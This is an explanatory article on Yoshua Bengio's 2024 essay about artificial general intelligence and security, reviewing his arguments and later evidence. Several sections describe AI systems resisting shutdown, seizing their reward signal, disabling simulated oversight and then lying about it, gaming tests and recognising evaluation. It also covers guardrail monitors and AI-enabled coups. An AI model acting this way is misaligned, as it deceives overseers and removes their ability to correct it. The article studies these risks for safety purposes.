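# Yoshua Bengio's 2024 essay on artificial general intelligence and national and international security

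## How the essay came to be written, 2023 to October 2024

*Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* is a short essay by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Aspen Strategy Group, an American foreign-policy forum, published it on 16 October 2024, and Bengio posted a slightly different version on his website two weeks later. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive skills. Bengio argues that such systems, and the stronger ones that might soon follow, could let a few people seize power or could escape human control, and that racing to build them before a rival makes both outcomes more likely. He asks governments to fund research on safe AI, control AI development more tightly, set up international institutions, and find ways to check that countries keep any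 treaty they sign.

### Bengio's turn to AI safety

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He began studying artificial neural networks as a graduate student in the 1980s. Research on these networks led to deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning.

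For most of his career, Bengio thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but ChatGPT changed his mind. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, that he now expected it within a few years to a couple of decades. The short end of that range worried him most because regulators and scientists would need longer to prepare. By then he had signed two public appeals. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 called for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful systems, and a one-sentence statement two months later ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton also signed the statement. LeCun, who worked for Meta, publicly disagreed with both. In *Introducing LawZero*, a June 2025 post about his new non-profit organisation, Bengio dates his change of scientific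 direction to 2023.

In November 2023 the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a survey of what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. A full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed the next January.

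Bengio cites the interim report from the first sentence of the essay, and four of the 33 endnotes in the Aspen version point to it. He cites it on the rise in AI capabilities, the concentration of control over the technology, the scientific grounds for his concern, and the lack of any highly reliable technique for building AI that is guaranteed to be safe. The report directly supports the last point, since its contributors found that no existing method gives quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced systems. Its support on loss of control is much weaker. The contributors called the plausibility of that risk highly contentious and judged the risk negligible for the systems of the day. They also recorded a disagreement over the pace of progress, with some experts thinking a slowdown by far the most likely course. According to a disclaimer, the report does not represent the views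 of its chair. The essay, likewise, is Bengio's own argument, and only some of the report's 75 contributors would have signed it.

### Four terms

AGI has no agreed precise definition, as the interim report's glossary notes. The glossary describes it as a potential future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio set the threshold at the level of a human expert on basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. In October he required only human-level ability "across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills". Anyone dating the arrival of AGI has to choose one of these definitions, because a system could meet the October one well before the July one.

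Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly surpasses people across those same skills. Most of the dangers in the essay come from ASI. AGI matters mainly because it would come before ASI, and the time between them could be short if AI systems took over AI research.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio calls a system that pursues its own goals in this way a rogue AI. Under the interim report's broader definition of control, a system is controllable if people can meaningfully determine or constrain its behaviour. The report's contributors pointed out that permanently losing control of a system need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long been almost impossible to recall once they spread, but they have not brought down the internet. The scenario that worries Bengio also requires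 a system capable enough to resist the people who try to stop it.

The essay uses the fourth term, decisive strategic advantage, without defining it. The term means a lead large enough for a company, a government or an AI system to overcome all rivals.

### The workshop in Aspen

The occasion for Bengio's essay was the Aspen Strategy Group's fortieth summer workshop, held on 19–22 July 2024, on national security in the age of AI. The group is a programme of the Aspen Institute that brings officials, executives, academics and journalists together to discuss US foreign policy problems. Over fifty members and invited experts attended, according to the group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2024* (2024), and the topics included AI's demand for energy and infrastructure, the changing threat landscape, defence acquisition and unmanned weapons. Allison (2024), who attended, describes the discussions as strictly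 off the record in *The National Insecurity of AI*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of his argument Bengio presented there, or how the former officials in the room responded to it.

The organisers asked participants how the United States, given competition with China, Russia, Iran and others, could use AI to advance its interests while working with allies to reduce the most serious risks. The answers appeared in October 2024 in the Aspen Strategy Group's *Intelligent Defense*, a collection of fifteen papers and newspaper pieces. About half had already been published elsewhere, but Bengio's paper was original to the collection.

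Bengio's essay is unusual in the collection, and is the only one of the fifteen with AGI in its title. Mark Esper, a former defence secretary, argued for quick adoption of advanced technology, and General David Petraeus and Andy Yakulis drew lessons for the Pentagon from the war in Ukraine. Jennifer Ewbank wrote about the uses of AI in American intelligence agencies, Daniel Poneman about energy, and Senator Chris Coons about deepfakes. A commentary in Arab News that recalls the Aspen Strategy Group's forty years of summer meetings briefly mentions the worry that superintelligent machines might come to control people, but treats the risks of "today's narrow AI" as more pressing. Bengio had the opposite priority. The group's press release, *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare* (2024), presented the collection as a case for American leadership in AI at a time of accelerating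 rivalry with China, whereas Bengio's text names neither country and treats a race as a danger to everyone in it. The group attached its usual notice that each author's opinions were their own.

Bengio cites a piece by a fellow contributor, the columnist David Ignatius, when he raises the possibility of partnerships between governments and private laboratories. Ignatius had published it in *The Washington Post* on 6 September, and the collection also includes it, under the title "No Manhattan Project for AI, but Maybe a Los Alamos".

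The acknowledgements give a better idea of the readers he had in mind. He thanks eight people for their comments. Three had worked on the interim report: Daniel Privitera as lead writer, David Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA as a senior adviser, and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila as a member of the secretariat. Valérie Pisano ran Mila, and Marc-Antoine Guérard had already commented on the Senate testimony. The other three came from law and national security. Susan Rice had been national security adviser to President Obama, Lawrence Lessig is a professor of law at Harvard, and Jason Matheny was then president of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military. Bengio cites two RAND studies in the endnotes, one on protecting AI models from theft and one on rules that computer chips could enforce.

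### Where the ideas came from

Bengio had already expressed most of the essay's ideas in public since 2023. His Senate testimony included his account of how people might lose control of an AI system. He told the senators that a system with almost any goal may work out that it must not be switched off, since it could then no longer reach the goal, and that this would bring it into conflict with anyone who tried to turn it off. He also presented early forms of the essay's institutional proposals: secure laboratories in several countries under multilateral oversight, a worldwide treaty, and a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He said less about concentrated power, mentioning it mostly as a side effect to guard against when governments restrict who may work with powerful AI.

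Two months later, the danger of concentrated power had become a central concern. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) warned that a few people who controlled superhuman AI would hold more power than anyone in history. He proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories, mostly publicly funded and spread across several democracies, that would share their results. If one member country fell to authoritarian rule, or one laboratory released a rogue AI, the others would have AI of comparable strength to counter it.

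The 2024 essay cites this article twice and keeps the network, but changes its purpose. In 2023, the laboratories were to develop defensive AI, largely in secret, in case regulation failed. In October 2024, Bengio presents the network as part of his answer to what kind of organisation should develop AGI and ASI. He also drops the condition that the members be democracies, and writes only of laboratories in different countries. He does not comment on either change. Both make the proposal more ambitious, since a body that builds the most powerful AI in the world needs far more trust from its members than one that prepares defences against it.

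The closest forerunner is the essay of July 2024, published ten days before the workshop opened. In it Bengio answers thirteen objections to worrying about AI, from the belief that AGI is centuries off to the charge that the concern is a version of Pascal's wager. He repeats much of this more briefly in the October essay, including the argument that a company that has trained one system to match the best human AI researchers can run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and multiply its research workforce overnight. He also repeats the requirement that no single person, company or government be able to abuse such power. In July he had already considered using advanced chips to verify a treaty, because software is easy to hide but only a handful of companies make the hardware that AGI would need. The October essay omits a July passage on the rivalry between the United States and China.

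The evidence on AI reasoning had changed since the summer. In 2023 Bengio told the Senate that he and LeCun thought AI was still missing aspects of reasoning. In July 2024 he wrote that current dialogue systems did not reason or plan as well as people, and that the breakthrough to watch for was one that combined the language skills of GPT-4 with the planning ability of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. On 12 September OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem internally before it answers. Bengio took this as a hint that the gap to human-level reasoning might be about to close. He cited Blocksworld, a set of simple planning problems, on which success had risen from 35.5% to 97.8%. The figures come from a paper by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues whose title begins "LLMs Still Can't Plan". Blocksworld is a narrow test, and Bengio hedged his conclusion heavily.

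### Two published texts

The o1 passages show that Bengio was still working on the essay well after the workshop. The endnotes give more exact dates. One cites a Wikipedia article as it stood on 13 October, and another gives 16 October, the day of publication, as the date of access. There are small signs of haste. The note for a sentence about AI agents that seek reward cites a Bloomberg newsletter on factions in Silicon Valley, which looks like a slip, and the collection's table of contents has "for" in the title where the paper has "on".

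The essay appeared on Bengio's website on 30 October 2024. The date comes from the site's feed, as relayed by RSS Parrot, an automated service. According to a note at the top, the Aspen Strategy Group published the essay first. Most of the text is the same in both versions, and few differences affect the argument.

| Passage | Aspen version | Site version |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI might arrive | A few years or a decade, on the estimates of many leading researchers | The same, plus a Metaculus forecast of over 20% for AGI before 2027 |
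| Possible delay | Not mentioned | Obstacles could hold AGI back for years or decades, but the precautionary principle still applies |
| Benefits of ASI | "Clearly, the potential benefits are tremendous" | "It is plausible that the potential benefits would be tremendous" |
| Who must not gain a decisive strategic advantage | Any ASI | Any ASI "and those who control it" |
| OpenAI's o1 | Could soon lead to more capable agents | The same, with the remark that OpenAI had not yet trained it for that |
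| Governing software | Seems hard | Seems hard "in a verifiable way" |
| Endnotes, thanks, biography | Included | Left out |

The site version also has a sentence on authoritarian regimes with nuclear weapons, which bears on the race between states.

Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts (Bengio calls it a prediction market, although nobody trades on it). The Metaculus figure, one of the two additions about timing, makes AGI look close. In the other, three sentences later, Bengio admits that AGI may be decades off. He can hold both positions because of the precautionary principle, the rule that a plausible catastrophe deserves action before anyone can prove that it will happen. Readers of the site version who doubt the forecast therefore still have a reason to keep reading. The Aspen version gives no such explicit reason at that point, although both versions close with an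 appeal for caution "even if we think that the likelihood of catastrophes is small".

The change in the sentence on benefits is harder to interpret. Bengio may have become less enthusiastic, or he may have wanted to present the gains as he does the dangers, as plausible rather than certain. The added words about "those who control it" are a clear improvement, because the sentence concerns people who use AI to gather power, and the Aspen wording refers only to restraining the machine.

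The publication dates do not establish which wording Bengio drafted first. He may have revised the essay for his own readers in the two weeks between publications, or he may have posted a fuller draft that the Aspen editors had trimmed.

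## The dangers the essay described: concentrated power and loss of control

### From AGI to superintelligence

Bengio first argues that once an AI system matched a company's best researchers, the company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. These copies would build AI that was even better at research, and ASI might follow AGI within a few months or a few years. He attributes this timetable to "some experts", but the endnote cites only Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness".

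The argument assumes that AI research is short of workers. But it is also short of computing power for experiments, and a hundred thousand copies sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for results. A survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), found that they were divided on the idea. The median respondent saw about an even chance that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years. But the median estimate was only 10% for the chance that AI would become vastly better than people within two years of matching them at every task.

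Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A share of that size does not yet amount to an explosion. If the 26% took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). How fast the share is growing matters more than its current size, because the work that people still lead limits the overall speed until little of it remains.

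"TasteVal" (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested the ability to choose which experiments to run, the skill that matters most when computing power is scarce. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Better choices partly make up for a shortage of chips, so the result weakens the main objection to Bengio's first step. However, eight tasks are still far from a laboratory's whole research programme, and neither measurement shows how long the gap between AGI and ASI would be.

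### Power in the hands of a few

Bengio argues that whoever sets an ASI's goals would have better science, planning and psychological insight than any rival organisation. They could use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop others from building their own ASI, turning a temporary lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Some would do this out of fear that an opponent would otherwise do it first.

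Bengio thinks this would remove an old protection. He argues that modern democracy grew out of postal systems, newspapers and later technologies because no single person could easily defeat a majority able to communicate and coordinate. The support for this history is thin. He cites an article about the post office and printers in the American Revolution and what appears to be a student paper on computers and the fall of the Soviet Union. Dictators have also made good use of newspapers and radio. However, his claim about the future does not depend on this history, because it requires only that an AI be strong enough to overcome people organised against it.

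Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a different protection in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who seizes power has so far needed soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse to help. AI that can do their jobs removes that check, even if the public can still communicate freely. A head of state or a company might replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone might also hide such a loyalty in systems that an army later adopts, or use exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy. This scenario requires less capable AI than Bengio's does. The AI only has to replace the people whose refusal would matter, which could happen well before ASI, and its owner need not overpower the rest of the world.

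A ruler can use an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to concentrate power only if it obeys, so the same system cannot pose the dangers of concentrated power and loss of control at the same moment. It could pose them one after the other. Bengio warns that totalitarian regimes are bad at correcting their own mistakes and might let a rogue ASI emerge by accident.

### Why an AI system might resist being switched off

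Bengio describes three ways an AI system could come to act to preserve itself. In the simplest, a person tells it to, perhaps because they want machines to replace humanity. This requires only that the person has access to a very capable system and that the system follows the instruction.

On the second route, nobody intends the result. Suppose an AI system's goal will be achieved with probability *p* if the system keeps running and *q* if people switch it off. If the chance of a shutdown is *s*, the goal's overall chance of being achieved is (1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*. Lowering *s* by an amount *d* raises that chance by *d*(*p* − *q*), so staying on helps whenever *p* is greater than *q*, almost regardless of what the goal is. Bengio cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" for this point. The paper gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off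 unless its designers took special precautions.

The same formula shows where the argument can fail. If someone else would finish the job equally well, *p* equals *q* and the system gains nothing by surviving. Resisting shutdown may also harm the goal more than it helps, or designers may find a way to make obeying a shutdown order part of the goal. Most importantly, the argument applies only if the system is already planning towards some long-term goal. Bengio assumes this too quickly when he writes that AGI would have human-level autonomy "by definition" once it could type commands on its own servers. He defines AGI by its cognitive skills, and a system could have those skills without pursuing a long-term goal.

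The third route starts from reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding successful behaviour. Here Bengio relies on Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne's "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that passes the number to the AI as its reward. From its experience, the AI can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever the camera sees. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. An AI that tried this would learn that it could do best by controlling the camera, and then by keeping away anyone who might take the camera back. It could always make its control a little more secure with more resources, which people also need.

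Cohen and his co-authors explicitly assume that the system forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally to maximise future reward, and has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended. They also assume that it loses little by experimenting and can beat the people who oppose it. The assumption about maximising reward is the most doubtful for current models, because rewards during training shape a model's behaviour but do not necessarily produce a model that plans to obtain reward.

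Experiments offer some support for these arguments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed attempted self-preservation among the possible early warnings from controlled experiments. It also called reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a test, a leading concern among evaluation designers. Reward hacking is much less drastic than seizing control of the reward from humans, but Cohen and his co-authors would expect to see this kind of behaviour first.

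In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to, covered it fully, and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", and gave self-preservation the same grade based on a few narrow experiments. The grade describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues note that this may never change for the most dangerous behaviours, since testing them realistically would be irresponsible. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter that Bengio signed, so any bias would probably have led to a less cautious verdict.

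The reviews disagree about whether models have situational awareness, the ability to use information about themselves and their circumstances. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned slightly against it. Bengio and colleagues write that leading models had begun to show it reliably, and according to the Singapore document, models can often tell when someone is testing them. The age of the evidence probably explains part of the difference, because Uuk and colleagues covered models only up to mid-2025. They also gave weight to tests of self-knowledge, which a model may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

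### The four threats

Bengio sorts the dangers into four lettered threats, because a remedy for one may make another worse:

- (a) Adversaries use advanced AI to attack a country, with weapons of mass destruction or through computer networks.
- (b) AI damages democratic processes, first through deepfakes and personalised persuasion and later through persuasion beyond human ability.
- (c) The first to control an ASI uses it to escape the rule of law, at home or across borders.
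- (d) People lose control to a rogue AI, which someone has released through carelessness or on purpose.

Bengio supports threats (c) and (d) mainly with the arguments above. For (a) and (b), he cites recent test results. He also uses a survey to show that many researchers take the worst outcomes seriously.

### What the researchers said about extinction

The survey Bengio quotes is by Grace and colleagues, who received answers from 2,778 researchers published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. He correctly quotes its summary, in which the share of researchers who put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more ranges from 37.8% to 51.4%. The range covers several differently worded questions. The low figure comes from a question about the long-run effects of AI that surpasses people at every task, while the other questions asked directly about extinction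 or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10% on the question about people's inability to control advanced AI and 5% on the others, so the 51.4% figure must come from the question about control.

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median for the narrower question was twice as high. Different people answered each version, and the wording probably made the difference. Grace and colleagues warn of such effects. They add that only 15% of those they contacted took part, and that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

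Later work has not narrowed the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe with Yann LeCun's of roughly zero, and reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Unfamiliarity may lower their estimates. Grace and colleagues found higher estimates among respondents who had thought more about the risks, but worried people are also more likely to think about them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) posed one of the survey's questions to 241 AI models. Their answers add little, since models learn from human writing, including writing about this subject. The survey supports Bengio's modest claim that many researchers accept the possibility, but it does not establish how large the risk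 is.

### Weapons and planning

For threat (a), Bengio points to OpenAI's o1, the first model to move from "low" to "medium" on the company's own scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He notes that medium was the highest level at which OpenAI's policy allowed a release. The concern has since grown. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. This does not prove that the models would provide such help, but o1's rating was an early warning of a concern that was affecting how companies released their products a year later.

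The rise on Blocksworld from 35.5% to 97.8% needs more qualification. The test involves restacking labelled blocks in a given order. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the lower score for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the problems. All 600 problems used three to five blocks. An early version of o1 solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Its score also dropped to 52.8% when the researchers disguised the small problems with unrelated words, and to 37.3% when they used random strings. When given impossible problems, it produced a full plan for more than half of them.

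Bengio's forecast that planning would keep improving nevertheless proved correct. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, built 360 much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld set. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when every name was replaced by random strings. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a smaller Google model averaged 97% on the older disguised problems and three similar sets. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan for problems with over 100 target blocks, although it failed intermittently as the problems grew.

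AI systems have thus largely overcome the weaknesses that Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2024. But getting better at puzzles may not make them more able to act in the world. In Blocksworld, every rule is known and nothing unexpected happens, whereas defenders would respond to an attack on a power grid.

### Persuasion

Bengio's evidence for threat (b) is a trial in which GPT-4 debated people. He writes that access to a subject's Facebook page made the model substantially more persuasive than human opponents, but the trial did not use Facebook pages. Bengio cites a news article from EPFL, a Swiss university, instead of the trial itself, and the mistake probably began there. In the article, *AI's new power of persuasion*, one of the researchers, Robert West, remarks on what could happen if someone combined Facebook likes with a language model.

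In the published version of *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report on 900 participants who held short debates with a person or with GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 had the participant's survey answers on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these answers than against a human without them. When GPT-4 lacked the answers, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody told the participants whom they were facing, but about three in four of those who debated GPT-4 recognised it as a machine.

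Salvi and colleagues also reported at first that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal information than without it. In September 2026 they withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) changes the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, just above the usual cutoff for significance. The trial shows that a model with personal information could out-argue ordinary people, but it does not establish whether the information was the reason.

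A far larger study suggests that personalisation matters little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with 19 AI models, and measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Asking the model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence moved opinions 2.3 points more than simply asking it to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the wider research on personalisation as conflicting, so the question remains open, but the essay was wrong to emphasise personalisation.

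Bengio was more accurate about extra training. He suspected that fine-tuning could make an open model such as Llama 3.1 more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made no significant difference. The other method generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and used a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, to pick the best. It raised the smallest Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding the much larger GPT-4o. This result makes threat (b) more worrying, because a small model is cheap to run and hard to control, but it slightly eases threat (c), since the owner of the biggest model would not be the only one with a persuasive model. Accuracy fell in the process. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), the most persuasive arguments tended to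 be the least accurate.

Bengio expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion, and it now has, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could earn cash bonuses. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching that let the debaters study the AI's methods narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

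The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume rather than from the skill with language that Bengio had expected. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants in these studies had also agreed to a conversation and received payment for it, whereas a voter can close the window. No experiment of this kind can show that persuasive AI would push a country towards totalitarian rule, the outcome Bengio fears.

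### The objection that AGI is a myth

*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) rejects the whole line of reasoning. It says that arguments about AGI rely on attributing human motives to machines that have none, and then assuming that superior intelligence would give those machines unlimited power over the physical world and institutions.

Bengio had answered the first charge in his July 2024 essay, arguing that AGI does not require consciousness and that a system's capabilities and goals matter instead. None of his three routes to self-preservation requires a machine to fear death. A person may give it the goal of surviving, or survival may improve its chance of achieving some other goal. Bengio and colleagues likewise define the abilities relevant to loss of control by a system's observable outputs, without assuming anything about inner experience. The charge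 still has some force against the experiments. Uuk and colleagues say it is unclear whether the deceptive behaviour in them reflects real goals or patterns elicited by artificial instructions. But a model that copied such a pattern in a real power station would do the same damage as one acting on real goals.

The second charge is stronger, because intelligence does not by itself provide factories, money or soldiers. Bengio's worst case, in which a rogue AI no longer needs people and kills them, requires a great deal of physical capacity. He mentions robotic manufacturing but does not explain how the AI would gain control of it. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI's power depends on how critical the systems around it are, what resources it can reach, and what people have authorised it to do. This partly supports the critics, but people routinely grant access, and companies under competitive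 pressure may do so sooner than is wise.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not adapt to surprises. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this reason is now weaker.

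## What the essay asked governments to do, and what they have done

Bengio sets one rule for all his recommendations, which is that governments have to reduce the four threats together. He gives the example of a country that hurries to build AGI before its adversaries do. It might protect itself from attack, but it would raise the risks to democracy and the risk of a rogue AI. Of his four recommendations, government control of AI development is the most likely to break the rule.

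### Research on AI with safety guarantees

Bengio wants large, urgent investment in AI whose safety guarantees would still hold at the level of AGI and ASI, with results before companies reach that level. He considers this most important for preventing loss of control, but also important for defending against attacks and protecting democracy. Making developers liable for major harm might push companies to do some of the work. He thinks non-profits may do it better, because they have no commercial reason to cut corners.

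Bengio admits that the research is itself risky, because an AI system that is better at predicting harm is also more capable in general. He would share some results with the world, such as methods for evaluating risks, but warns that sharing others would increase every threat on his list. He does not say who would decide which results are safe to share.

On the technical side, he cites *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system is about to take and blocks the dangerous ones. Because nobody knows the true probability that an action will cause harm, the guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. It updates the probability of each theory with Bayes' rule as data come in, and relies on the prediction of the most pessimistic plausible theory.

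Suppose there are three theories, which were equally probable before any data arrived:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm from the action if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 4% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 4.7%, so a guardrail that allowed anything below 5% would let the action through. But if theory C is true, the action will probably cause harm. Bengio and his co-authors rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep theory *i* on a shortlist if

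P(*i* | data) ≥ α × (the combined probability of *i* and all theories ranked above it).

The number α, between 0 and 1, determines how readily the guardrail discards unlikely theories. If α is 0.04, theory C stays on the shortlist, because 0.05 is more than 0.04 × 1. The highest estimate on the shortlist is then 60%, and the guardrail blocks the action. If α is 0.1, theory C drops out, the highest remaining estimate is 4%, and the action goes ahead.

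The paper proves that the true theory stays on the shortlist at every step with probability at least 1 − α/*P*, where *P* is the probability of the true theory before any data. Here *P* is one third, so that probability is at least 88% for the cautious setting and at least 70% for the other. As long as the true theory is on the shortlist, the real chance of harm cannot exceed the highest estimate from the theories on it.

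This proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered and that the probabilities are exact. Bengio and his co-authors tried the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too large. At most 1,024 theories could describe the machine, so they could calculate everything exactly. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was small, leaving the player with little, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. In between, it did about as well as simply averaging the theories. Exact calculation is impossible in the real world, so a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an AI agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The paper lists this among six open problems, along with the drawbacks of too much caution.

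In February 2025 Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain and predict events without pursuing goals, and could help human researchers or serve as a guardrail on AI agents that other developers build. That June Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. LawZero started with US$30 million from donors and later won a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. Public money for a non-profit safety laboratory is very close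 to what Bengio asked for.

LawZero's main theoretical result came out in July 2026. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictor can understand agents without becoming one if its developers do two things. First, they must label the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor treats human goals as facts to explain and does not imitate them. Second, they must never reward the predictor for what happens after it answers, since that would teach it to steer events. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the training favours them. Under stated assumptions, they prove that training is very unlikely to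 produce one.

The proof depends heavily on those assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. The paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so a predictor that meets this standard could still miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The last gap is serious because customers pay for agents, and anyone could turn a good predictor into one by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.

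Another LawZero experiment shows that conventional models may be difficult to test. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while the models processed a particular sentence. All the models could easily identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Training sometimes uses similar disturbances, so LawZero raises the possibility that a model could recognise when it is being trained and behave differently.

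Bengio wanted solutions before companies reached AGI. In July 2026 LawZero was still proposing the experiments that would test its assumptions.

### Government visibility and control

Private companies develop nearly all frontier AI. Bengio wants governments to see what these companies are building and to have enough control to stop an unsafe release or prevent the theft of a powerful model. Regulation might be enough. If not, he suggests partnerships in which companies would do most frontier work "under a secured governmental umbrella" and sell safe products derived from it. He mentions outright nationalisation but thinks it unlikely.

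Allison calls nationalisation "sheer fantasy" in the United States because people there trust their government far less than they did after the Second World War and politicians depend on money from wealthy people and companies. Without a major catastrophe, he expects Washington to have no more success in limiting AI over the next decade than it had with social media companies. Bengio largely agrees with him about nationalisation, but Allison's reasons also count against a partnership, because a company that can defeat a takeover in Congress can probably weaken the terms of a partnership too.

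Bengio says a partnership would help with all four threats. This is doubtful for the seizure of power by whoever controls an ASI. Better security would make it harder for outsiders to steal a model, but government involvement would also give a president who wanted to misuse the model easier access to it.

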